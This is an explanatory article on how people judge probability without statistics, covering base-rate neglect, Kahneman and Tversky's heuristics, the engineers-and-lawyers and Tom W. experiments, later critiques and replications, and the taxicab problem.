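# Heuristics, Scripts and the Idea of the Normal: How People Judge What Is Likely Without Statistics

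## Base rates, heuristics, scripts and the senses of "normal"

The psychology of judgment under uncertainty is the study of how people decide how likely something is when they cannot be sure, such as who will win an election, whether a defendant is guilty or whether a patient has a disease. A statistical answer starts from how often things of that kind happen, but people often go by how closely the case resembles a type, how coherent a story is, or how events of that sort ought to go. The best-known work on this comes from two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began working together in 1969. Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in economics for it in 2002, six years after Tversky's death. The same habits matter in law and medicine, partly because "normal" can mean common, proper or healthy.

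### Base rates and evidence

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe a man named Steve, whom a former neighbor calls shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail and little interest in people. The question is whether Steve is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer.

Two kinds of information bear on the answer. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the relevant group, here the share of librarians among librarians and farmers combined. Individuating information is evidence about the particular case, such as the neighbor's sketch, a witness report or a test result.

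Suppose that a region has 20 librarians and 400 farmers, and that 40% of the librarians and 10% of the farmers fit the sketch. Then 8 librarians fit it, and so do 40 farmers. Of the 48 people who fit, 8 are librarians, or 1 in 6. A librarian is four times as likely as a farmer to fit the description, and yet a person who fits the description is five times as likely to be a farmer. (The numbers are double those in 3Blue1Brown's *Bayes' theorem*, an online mathematics lesson. Tversky and Kahneman gave no ratio and wrote only that there are many more farmers.)

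Bayes' rule gives the same result without the head count. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 5, for example, are a probability of 1 in 6. In the odds form, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

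or, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For Steve, the odds before the evidence are 20 to 400, or 1 to 20. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, which is 4. The odds after the evidence are therefore 4 to 20, or 1 to 5.

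With starting odds of 1 to 20, Steve is more likely to be a librarian only if the sketch fits librarians more than 20 times as often as it fits farmers, and few personality sketches separate the two groups that well. A sketch that fits both groups equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. The neighbor's sketch raises the probability that Steve is a librarian from 1 in 21, about 5%, to about 17%. But someone who looks only at the sketch takes the odds to be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, or none, is called base-rate neglect.

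A related mistake is to read a conditional probability backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people that old died that year. The percentages differ so much because there were roughly seven times as many people 75 or older as there were deaths.

People disagree about which group should supply the base rate, though not about the arithmetic. 3Blue1Brown mentions that some psychologists complain the puzzle doesn't specify who Steve is. He might be an American picked at random, an acquaintance of the experimenters, or the sort of person the reader is likely to meet, and many readers meet more librarians than farmers. The psychologist Craig McKenzie points out more generally, in a 2005 survey of research on judgment, that any case belongs to indefinitely many groups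 and that there is no agreed way to pick the right one. So answering "librarian" is not by itself proof of an error. Experiments are a fairer test when the experimenters tell participants which population the person comes from and what proportion of it each group makes up.

### Answering an easier question

A heuristic is a simple judgment that people use in place of a harder one. It often works well enough, but it sometimes leads to predictable errors. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to how people judge distance. The more sharply an object appears, the nearer it seems. This is a decent rule because, within any one scene, distant things look more blurred. But the rule leads people to overestimate distances on a hazy day and underestimate them on a very clear one.

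Their article described three heuristics for judging uncertain quantities and events. Representativeness is judging probability by how closely a case resembles the type. Availability is judging it by how easily instances come to mind. Anchoring is starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. None of these is foolish. In a region with 200 librarians and 200 farmers, 80 librarians and 20 farmers would fit the neighbor's sketch, so someone judging by resemblance alone would be right to bet that Steve is a librarian. But he resembles a librarian just as much where farmers outnumber librarians twenty to one, and there the same bet would probably be wrong.

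For a long time it was less clear what the heuristics have in common. In the Nobel lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) admitted that the 1974 article never defined "heuristic". The lecture defines it in terms of attribute substitution, an idea Kahneman had since worked out with the psychologist Shane Frederick. A person sets out to judge one thing, the target attribute, but a related thing, the heuristic attribute, comes to mind more readily. The person judges that instead and gives the result as the answer to the original question. Someone who wonders what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect judge whether examples of quick break-ups come easily to mind. With Steve, the target attribute is the probability that he is a librarian, and the heuristic attribute is his resemblance to one.

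Kahneman called substitution a "silent process". On this account, people understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one. Slower, deliberate thinking could catch the mistake, but people check their intuitions only lightly. Frederick tested this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The correct answer is five cents. Ten cents springs to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 on its own. Half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students gave a wrong answer, though any of them could have checked it in seconds.

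This led Kahneman to amend the comparison with distance. People can see that a day is hazy and could allow for it when judging distance, but mostly they don't. A lasting error therefore requires both a misleading first impression and a failure to correct it, even when the person knows enough to do so.

The evidence for substitution varies in quality. Tversky and Derek Koehler had participants judge the home team's chances in 20 basketball games and later rate the strength of the teams, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.99. But as Kahneman concedes, it is reasonable to judge who will win by asking who is stronger, so participants may simply have read the question sensibly. A survey by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz is more suggestive. They asked college students how happy they were with life in general and then how many dates they had had in the last month. The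 answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, presumably because students still had their love lives in mind when they answered the harder question about happiness. Even so, some students might have taken the second question as a follow-up to the first. Better evidence comes from experiments in which one group's ranking of outcomes by probability almost exactly matches another group's ranking by resemblance, since it is hard to believe that educated adults think "probability" and "resemblance" mean the same thing.

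If Kahneman is right, people who know a statistical rule will apply it when something reminds them of it in time. Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and their colleagues gave people problems with the same formal structure in different settings. Participants reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sports, and rarely about the psychology of individuals. Yet many questions that arise in courtrooms and everyday life are about individuals.

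### Scripts and the senses of "normal"

People can also judge what is likely from a script, a stored sequence of the roles and actions they expect in a familiar kind of situation. The script for a restaurant meal has a customer who sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and a waiter who brings the food and the bill.

A script may be a fair summary of what usually happens, but it may also contain a good deal about what is supposed to happen. Someone who predicts how a person or event will be from an idea of how it ought to be is relying on a prescriptive template. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) suggested that people often do this in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, a paper on how people pick out the cause of an event and why those judgments depend on what they regard as normal. They proposed that people may keep no count of what others actually do, and may work instead from an idea of what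 others should do. In support, they cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people are often poor at explicit statistical reasoning. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people use ideas about proper conduct instead.

The word "normal" certainly makes the step easy to take, because it has at least three senses.

In its statistical sense, "normal" means common. A statistical norm may be an average, a majority or a range that includes most cases. Once we know whom to count, we can determine whether something is normal in this sense by counting.

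"Normal" can also mean proper. A prescriptive norm is a standard of what people ought to do or what they approve of. Morals, laws and institutional policies are norms of this kind. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a company that forbids absence from work without a doctor's note. This policy would still be a norm even if every employee ignored it.

Finally, "normal" can mean healthy, or working as it should. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), another paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, uses hearts and spark plugs as examples. They group this sense with the prescriptive ones, since a faulty heart falls short of a standard. There is a good case for keeping it separate. A doctor who finds that a patient's heart is not normal isn't blaming the patient, and neither counting how many people have similar hearts nor consulting a rulebook could show that the doctor was wrong.

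The senses of "normal" often agree, so people can often mix them without going wrong. Most hearts work in the common way and are also healthy. But tooth decay is common and unhealthy, while left-handedness is uncommon but not a fault. Schools nonetheless forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hand well into the twentieth century. Halpern and Hitchcock see this as a fallacious inference from the premise that most people write with the right hand to the conclusion that using the left is somehow wrong. A prescriptive template leads people to make the opposite inference, from what is proper to what is likely, which typically produces a bad forecast.

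Psychologists who study judgment also use "norm" in a fourth sense, to mean a rule of correct reasoning. Bayes' rule, which McKenzie describes as a normative model in this sense, specifies how confident a person should be in a hypothesis, given their earlier confidence and the strength of the new evidence. Psychologists who write that participants violated a norm by neglecting base rates mean that the participants reasoned incorrectly, not that they behaved unusually or wronged anyone.

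### The change of view between 1967 and 1974

Psychologists once thought that people kept to this last kind of norm fairly well. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles, with more than 160 experiments, on how people estimate quantities such as averages, correlations and probabilities. They likened the mind to an intuitive statistician and concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for psychological models of inference. In a typical experiment of the period, someone drew poker chips one at a time from a bag with, for example, 70 chips of one color and 30 of another, and participants estimated the probability that a given color was in the majority. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. According to Johnson-Laird's *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky* (2024), psychologists then took it for granted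 that people's mistakes were not systematic.

Tversky and Kahneman rejected this view in a 1974 article that does not cite the 1967 review. They argued that people rely on a few heuristics that reduce hard estimates to simpler judgments. They had put it more bluntly in 1972, writing that man "is not Bayesian at all" in evaluating evidence (quoted by McKenzie).

The two bodies of work find opposite errors. Participants with the poker chips gave new evidence too little weight, whereas a person who neglects the base rate gives it too much. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, trace part of the disagreement to a change in method. They analyzed 604 experiments and found that researchers before 1974 more often let participants learn from a series of observations, while later researchers mostly gave them a written scenario.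 They conclude that removing the chance to learn did much to make people look error-prone. This is plausible and fits both sets of results. It is not altogether reassuring, because a juror hears one case, mostly in words, and has no series of similar cases to learn from.

McKenzie cautions that the share of people who err in the later experiments is a poor guide to how often people err in ordinary life. The experimenters looked for problems on which the heuristic and the normative rule give different answers, since only those problems reveal which one a person is using. In ordinary life, the two may usually agree. Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "usually effective", though nearly all their examples are of failure. How much harm a heuristic does depends on the setting and on who suffers from the mistake, so it has to be worked out case by case.

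## The engineers and lawyers experiment

Much of the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from experiments in which people guess someone's occupation or field of study from a short personality sketch. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used such sketches to test the hypothesis that people predict by representativeness. If so, their predictions should follow resemblance even where it is a poor guide, and should change little when the base rate changes.

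### Tom W.

The first test used a sketch of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W. In the sketch, Tom is very intelligent but not truly creative. He likes order and tidy systems, and his writing is dull apart from some corny puns and flashes of science fiction. He has little sympathy for other people but has a deep moral sense.

Three groups each answered a different question. One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. Another 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. These students also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school from the results of projective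 tests, which ask a person to interpret inkblots or other ambiguous material.

The average answers were as follows, with low ranks for the most similar and most likely fields:

| Field | Estimated share of students | Rank by similarity | Rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
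| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The similarity and likelihood rankings are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Judged likelihood correlated with the estimated size of the field at −0.65. This correlation is negative because Tom happens to resemble students in small fields, not because people marked big fields down for their size. The similarity ranking by itself correlates with size at about −0.6. The psychology students' likelihood judgments show no sign of a shift back toward the larger fields.

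More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. Yet the first group had estimated that humanities and education had almost three times as many students. The two fields would be equally likely only if the sketch fit computer science students about three times as often as it fit students of humanities and education.

A good sketch could do that, so Kahneman and Tversky asked the psychology students how good they thought such evidence was. Their median estimate was that predictions of a student's field would be right 23% of the time if based on projective tests, and 53% if based on high school seniors' own accounts of their interests and plans. Someone who always answered "humanities and education" would be right about 20% of the time, if the first group's estimates were accurate. So the students had a low opinion of the evidence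 they had just relied on. A person can think little of projective tests in general and still find one particular sketch informative, so this doesn't prove that each student was wrong about computer science. But the ranking as a whole is harder to defend, because weak evidence should have left the nine fields roughly in order of size.

Tom was also only one case, and the instructions didn't explain how the experimenters had picked him. A larger study dealt with both problems. It used five sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counselor after an interview, and participants were told that the five had been picked at random from those who had since become graduate students. Kahneman and Tversky told 55 participants that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and another 50 that the figure was about 27%. The second group had much more reason to stay close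 to the base rates, but they didn't. The average correlation between a participant's likelihood ranking and the size of the fields was 0.13 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, a difference well within chance. For every sketch, judged likelihood and similarity correlated at 0.88 or higher. Participants ranked library science as the most likely field for one boy, although it was the smallest of the nine.

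The warning did lower people's confidence. On average, the first group gave their top choice a 70% chance of being right, and the second group gave theirs 56%. But 56% is still twice the success rate that the experimenters had just quoted to them.

After the five sketches, participants considered Don, knowing only that he had taken part in the original study and was now a first-year graduate student. This time their rankings correlated with the estimated base rates at 0.74. They evidently knew roughly which fields were large and used that knowledge when they had no other useful information.

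### Thirty engineers or seventy

In these studies participants had to supply the base rates from memory, and perhaps it didn't occur to them to do so. In the next experiment, the instructions included the base rate, so participants no longer had to think of it themselves.

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. They told another 86 people the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred. Half of each group judged the probability that each man was an engineer and the other half judged the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. The experimenters promised a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

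One of the five men was Jack, who is 45 and married with four children. He is conservative, careful and ambitious, takes no interest in politics, and spends most of his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Nobody knows the correct probability that Jack is an engineer, because nobody knows how much more often such a description fits engineers than lawyers. The design gets around this by comparing the two groups. Call the unknown likelihood ratio R. By Bayes' rule,

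odds of "engineer" with 70 engineers = 70/30 × R

odds of "engineer" with 30 engineers = 30/70 × R

Dividing the first line by the second cancels R:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

So the odds in one group should be 5.44 times the odds in the other, whatever the sketch contains. This assumes only that both groups treat the sketch as equally strong evidence, which is reasonable when the groups differ only in the numbers they read.

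Suppose that Jack's description fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. With 30 engineers, the odds are 30/70 × 4, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, about 63%. With 70 engineers, they are 70/30 × 4, or 28 to 3, which is 28/31, about 90%. The factor of 5.44 is the same for every sketch, but in percentage points the gap shrinks as the evidence gets stronger:

| How much better the sketch fits engineers | Correct answer, 30 engineers | Correct answer, 70 engineers | Gap in points |
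|---|---|---|---|
| Equally well | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| 4 times | 63% | 90% | 27 |
| 20 times | 90% | 98% | 8 |

The participants' answers differed much less than this. Averaged over the five sketches, they put the probability of "engineer" at 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. A person who says 50% in the first case should say about 84% in the second. That benchmark is somewhat too strict for an average over several sketches, because the base rate matters little when a sketch points strongly to one profession. But when Kahneman and Tversky plotted the median answers for each sketch separately, all five points lay closer to the line for no base-rate effect than to the curve for Bayes' rule.

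The 5-point difference was still statistically significant (t = 3.23, p < .01), so it is more accurate to say that participants overall gave the base rate far too little weight than that they ignored it. Kahneman and Tversky called the effect slight, though in places they too wrote that people ignore prior probabilities.

### Dick and the man with no description

A small gap between the two groups' answers is hard to interpret when the description strongly suggests one profession, since even perfect reasoners in the two groups would give similar answers. The clearest test is a description that gives no information about the person's profession, because the groups' answers should then differ by 40 points.

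Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description to give no clue about whether the man was an engineer or a lawyer. Dick is 30 and married with no children. He is able and motivated, his colleagues like him, and he promises to do well in his field. The participants agreed that these details didn't separate engineers from lawyers. Their median estimate of the probability that Dick was an engineer was 50%, whether the group contained 30 engineers or 70. The correct answers were 30% and 70%.

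At the end, the same people judged a randomly chosen man about whom they knew nothing. This time the median estimates were 30% and 70%, which were both correct.

The argument depends more on these two results than on the averages. The answers about the unknown man show that participants had taken in the base rate and knew how to use it. Learning that Dick gets on well with his colleagues should not have changed their answers, because it doesn't help distinguish an engineer from a lawyer, but it moved them from the right answer to 50%. They would say 50% if they judged by which profession Dick resembled more and found that he resembled both equally.

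Some participants may have written 50% to mean that they couldn't tell. This would still be a mistake, because the base rate gave them a better answer, and they gave that answer when they had no description.

Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to matter more in some other judgments. There is no familiar stereotype of a student who wins a fellowship, as there is of an engineer or a lawyer, so someone asked whether a student will win one would probably think of a cutoff on a scale of ability. The percentage of winners helps to locate that cutoff. Kahneman and Tversky also expected very high or very low base rates to have some effect even where stereotypes are clear. They left it to later research to establish exactly when people use base rates.

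### The same error with grades

The hypothesis also covers predictions of numbers, where the average serves as the base rate. The weaker the evidence about a student, the closer the best guess of the student's grades should be to the class average. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

Kahneman and Tversky showed people descriptions of college freshmen, such as "intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hardworking, and inquisitive". One group judged how impressive each description was compared with those of other freshmen. Another group predicted how each student would rank in grades at the end of the year. The predictions were about as extreme as the evaluations, although they should have been less extreme because predicting grades involves much more uncertainty. The typical spread was 25.7 percentile points for the evaluations and 24.0 for the predictions. In a version with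 paragraph-length reports, the spreads were 22.2 and 21.4.

Another experiment separated the quality of the evidence from its resemblance to the outcome. Three groups predicted students' grade averages from the same ten percentile scores, but each group was told that the scores measured something different. The first group believed they were the students' rankings in grades, so it only had to convert one scale into another. The second believed they came from a test of "mental concentration" on which the same person's results could vary widely with mood and sleep. Its predictions were just as extreme as the first group's, even though the test was unreliable. The third group believed the scores came from a test of sense of humor, and its predictions were closer to the average, though not close enough. People seem to have made some allowance for weak evidence when it didn't resemble academic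 ability, but almost none when it did.

Expertise did little to prevent this error. In the Israeli army, experienced officers predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer training. They knew from research that their predictions were only moderately accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, but the grades they predicted varied almost as much as the real ones. The main difference was that they predicted too few failures.

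### Letting people watch the draw

Bayes' rule gives the answers in the table only if the descriptions are drawn at random from the hundred. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued in *Presentation and Content* that this condition rarely holds when people guess professions in ordinary life. For example, the guests at a dean's birthday party are not a random sample of the country, so someone who meets a 50-year-old man there shouldn't start from the national share of each profession. A participant with sensible habits might therefore disregard the base rate unless something made the random draw vivid.

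Participants in the 1973 experiment could not check the experimenters' story that the descriptions had been drawn at random. The story was false, and Kahneman and Tversky had written the descriptions themselves. Participants who noticed how closely Jack fits the stereotype of an engineer had some reason to be suspicious, but nobody asked the participants whether they were.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the idea with 97 students at the University of Constance. They used Jack, Dick and four descriptions that close friends of real engineers and lawyers had provided. About half the students only read that the selection was random, as in 1973. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one. This version also involved a trick, since all ten sheets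 in an urn carried the same description so that every student would judge the same six men.

The average probabilities of "engineer" were:

| | 30% engineers | 70% engineers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six men, draw described | 46.8% | 56.6% | 9.8 |
| All six men, draw watched | 43.9% | 61.2% | 17.3 |
| Dick, draw described | 60.0% | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| Dick, draw watched | 55.6% | 73.4% | 17.8 |

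Under Bayes' rule, the average gap should have been about 28 points. On a scale where 0 is complete neglect of the base rate and 1 is full agreement with Bayes' rule, watching the draw raised the students' score from 0.35 to 0.63. The change for Dick matters most because he was the strongest case for neglect.

Even the students who only read about the draw showed twice the 1973 effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their descriptions of real people, who are less stereotyped than Jack, because the base rate can affect judgments more when the other evidence is moderate. They calculated that a strongly stereotyped description, one that fits engineers about 32 times as often as lawyers, would produce a gap of under 6 points in people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly. This is a good objection to the 1973 average of 5 points, but it doesn't apply to the original result for Dick.

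Other researchers had already obtained different results for Dick without using an urn. Wells and Harvey found averages of 54% and 36% in 1978, and Ginosar and Trope found a still larger gap in 1980. Gigerenzer and colleagues noticed that the studies used different numbers of descriptions. Ginosar and Trope gave each person one, Wells and Harvey gave two, and the 1973 experiment gave five. Perhaps a few colorful stereotypes get people into the habit of reading for personality, and they then read Dick's description the same way. In the Constance data, students who had only read about the draw seemed to use the base rate for Dick when his description came first. This explanation is plausible but still a guess, because only four students in each condition read his description first and the pattern was not statistically significant (p = .086).

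The students also described how they had reached their answers. Of those who read about the draw, 26% said they used resemblance alone, and about 42% said they used resemblance first and turned to the base rate if the description didn't settle the matter. Roughly a quarter said they used the base rate from the start, alone or combined with the description, compared with nearly 39% of those who watched the draw. The reports matched the answers well. Students who said they used only base rates gave average answers of exactly 30% and 70%, while those who said they used only resemblance averaged 46% and 54%.

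So an average in between may describe hardly anyone. Later experiments also found that when a description conflicted with the base rate, people's estimates tended to agree with one or the other instead of falling in the middle. Base rates also influenced the answers of people told to respond intuitively, which is evidence against the idea that people use them only when slower thinking corrects a first impression.

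Gigerenzer and colleagues then tried a more familiar subject, German league soccer. Students saw a team's win rate for a season and the halftime score of one of its games, picked at random, and judged the probability that the team had won that game. The problem has the same structure as Jack's, with the win rate as the base rate and the halftime score as the evidence. But fans make this kind of judgment every week, and the students' answers were indistinguishable from answers that follow Bayes' rule.

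### Reduced or gone?

Gerd Gigerenzer, the Constance study's first author, later wrote that base-rate neglect "disappears" when people do the drawing themselves. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that the study's own data contradict this. Even with the urn, the answers for all six men fell short of Bayes' rule by about 7 to 16 points, always in the direction that representativeness predicts. Only one of the six shortfalls was statistically significant, but with about 25 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

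They also cited several other experiments in which people drew random samples, for instance by taking numbered balls from a bingo cage, and still gave the base rate too little weight. Griffin and Dukeshire, who used the urn design in 1993, found considerably larger shortfalls than the Constance group had. Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument here, because watching the draw reduces the neglect of base rates but doesn't eliminate it.

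Their reply also departed somewhat from the wording of 1973. They now described stated base rates as "generally underweighted but not ignored", and listed other changes that increase the base rates' influence: putting the base rate after the description, varying it from one question to the next, or encouraging people to think like statisticians.

People can neglect base rates even after learning from a series of cases. In a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower, which Kahneman and Tversky describe, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis each time. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants later estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rarer disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

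The two sides also disagreed about which experiment mattered most. Kahneman and Tversky pointed to the rankings of graduate fields, which they considered the most direct evidence for representativeness. Gigerenzer had dismissed the Tom W. study because nothing showed that Tom had been chosen at random. Kahneman and Tversky answered that participants in the study with five boys were explicitly told the selection was random, and the result was the same.

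In a rejoinder, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) turned from whether the errors disappear to why they appear in some cases and not others. He argued that "representativeness" is a label for a result, and that nobody had specified when people use it or what mental steps it involves. It therefore explains "too little and too much", because a psychologist can say that people who neglect the base rate are using representativeness and that people who rely on it too heavily are anchoring on it. Gigerenzer also denied that the laws of probability are the right standard for every statement about a single event, since some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events.

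The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because representativeness doesn't predict how much a vivid draw should help or why soccer should be easier than professions. But it made a risky prediction about Tom W., since the rankings by similarity and by likelihood could easily have differed. Kahneman and Tversky argued that a quantity people can rate needs no prior definition, just as researchers can study loudness by asking listeners how loud a sound is. Such ratings are enough to test whether people use resemblance, but they don't show how.

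In *Associative learning and representativeness*, Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025) have since derived the heuristic from a mathematical model of memory, in which evidence brings to mind the hypotheses associated with it. In their account, people discount a hypothesis more when it could also have produced other evidence, even though that other evidence is irrelevant to the case at hand. The model reproduces the main experimental findings on representativeness, which answers much of the complaint that the heuristic is only a word.

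### Repeating the experiments

Direct replications of this work came late. The broader idea of representativeness has held up well. In a preregistered experiment, whose plan the researchers had filed in advance, 623 people recruited online worked through nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, and eight of the original results held. But that paper dealt with other consequences of the heuristic, such as neglect of sample size. In one of its problems, which McKenzie recounts, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15. Participants tended to think that both would have the same number of days when more than 60% of the babies were boys, but the small hospital would have more, because small samples stray from the average more often. Replicating these results supports the general hypothesis but doesn't show how much weight people give to base rates.

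A full replication of the 1973 paper is in preparation. Chan and Feldman (2024) submitted the plan, *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, as a registered report, which means reviewers assess the methods before data collection (Stage 1) and the finished paper afterwards (Stage 2). The plan covers all seven studies, with close copies of five and looser versions of the two on graduate fields. *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, the first response to reviewers, sets a strict significance threshold of .005. A later response, *Reply to 3rd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, gives a target of 800 participants. No Stage 2 results appear to be out as of December 2026. The figure of 1,309 participants in the draft abstract and the results in the draft come from random placeholder data.

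*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a large modern test of one part of the experiment, the description of Jack. People who read that there were 30 engineers put the probability that Jack was one of them at 52% on average, and those who read that there were 70 put it at 68%. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 52% and 71%. Both gaps are more than three times the average gap of 1973. The comparison is loose, because the original figure covers five descriptions and each person in the new survey judged only Jack, a format in which earlier studies had also found larger effects. Under Bayes' rule, a person who says 52% with 30 engineers should say about 86% with 70. The benchmark for a group average is somewhat lower because people's answers differ, but as a rough estimate, the gap between the groups was about half what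 it should have been.

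## The taxicab problem

The taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1972, also tests whether people use base rates. Unlike the problems with personality sketches, it states how reliable the evidence is. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives a version that runs roughly as follows.

A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night. Two cab companies, Green and Blue, operate in the city, and 85% of the cabs are Green while 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions as on the night of the accident, and finds that the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time and wrongly 20% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

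### The calculation and the usual answer

Before the witness speaks, the odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "Blue" = 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17

probability of "Blue" = 12 / (12 + 17) = 12/29 ≈ 41%

A count of 100 such accidents gives the same result, provided that the two companies' cabs have accidents in proportion to their numbers:

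| | Witness says "Blue" | Witness says "Green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab was Blue | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cab was Green | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 of those times. So the testimony raises the probability of a Blue cab from 15% to 41%, but a Green cab is still more likely. The two colors would be equally likely if the witness were right 85% of the time.

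Most people give a much higher answer. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, reported that the median and most common answers were both 80% across three early studies with a total of 147 participants. In the most recent of the three, 36% of 52 people answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out of the problem, almost everyone answered 15%.

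The witness is right in 80 of the 100 cases in the table, but the chance that a particular report is right depends on the color reported. "Green" is right 68 times out of 71, or 96% of the time, and "Blue" only 12 times out of 29, or 41%. It is therefore a mistake, though a tempting one, to use the witness's overall accuracy of 80% as the probability that this particular report is right.

Resemblance can't explain this error as it does the answers about Jack and Dick, because the taxicab problem includes no personality sketch to compare with a stereotype. Bar-Hillel added that representativeness only partly explained the earlier results, since it accounts for how people judge the evidence in a sketch but not for why they then fail to combine that judgment with the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that base-rate neglect extends well beyond representativeness.

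### Dropping what seems less relevant

To test whether something in the wording misleads people, researchers tried many variations on about 350 participants. The typical answer still relied only on the witness. The variations included presenting the witness's evidence before the cab numbers, swapping the colors, having the witness name the more common color, changing the base rate to 60% or 50%, and replacing the figures with phrases such as "most of the cabs in the city are Blue".

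Another possibility is that people fall for the argument about the witness. Bar-Hillel, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, therefore wrote a problem without a witness. Among adults aged 25 to 35, 80% are married and 20% are single, and the percentage of suicides is three times as high among single people. Of 100 suicides in this age group, how many were single? The odds that any one of them was single are 20/80 × 3, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. But the median answer among 37 people was 75, which would be right only if the two groups were the same size. People could also get 75 by misreading the problem to mean that single people account for three times as many suicides in total, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because people gave similar answers when the problem stated each group's suicide rate directly.

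Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think they should. On this account, people sort information into rough levels of relevance. If one item seems more relevant than another, they base their answer on it alone, and they combine items only when they seem equally relevant. They consider how informative items are only within a level, so a weak piece of evidence can override a strong base rate. An item seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case, as the witness's report does, or if it seems to point to a cause. For example, the difference in suicide rates between single and married people suggests that being single puts people at risk, whereas the number of single people looks like a mere statistic.

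Don Lyon and Paul Slovic found the best direct evidence that people regard base rates as irrelevant. They asked participants to choose among three arguments, which were that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the third argument gave the correct reasoning.

A problem about dreams shows how strongly an apparent cause can mislead people. Participants read that 80% of adults report dreaming and 20% don't, and that in close to 70% of married couples both partners fall in the same group. They then estimated the chance that a non-dreamer's husband is also a non-dreamer. The typical answer was 70%, as if people tended to marry their own kind. But couples paired at random would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so knowing that the wife is a non-dreamer doesn't change the chance that her husband is one,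 which is 20%. Both figures describe whole populations, but participants relied on the one that seemed to reveal a tendency.

If the relevance account is right, people should combine two items that seem equally relevant, and they often did. When one witness, right 80% of the time, named the rarer color and another, right 70% of the time, named the common one, 14 of 27 participants put the probability of the rarer color at 55%, halfway between the 80% and 30% that the two witnesses imply separately. When both named the rarer color, 24 of 29 participants answered 75%, again the midpoint. Averaging is the wrong method, and with the base rate included, the correct answers are about 23% and 62% if the witnesses err independently. But these responses show that people can handle two uncertain sources at once.

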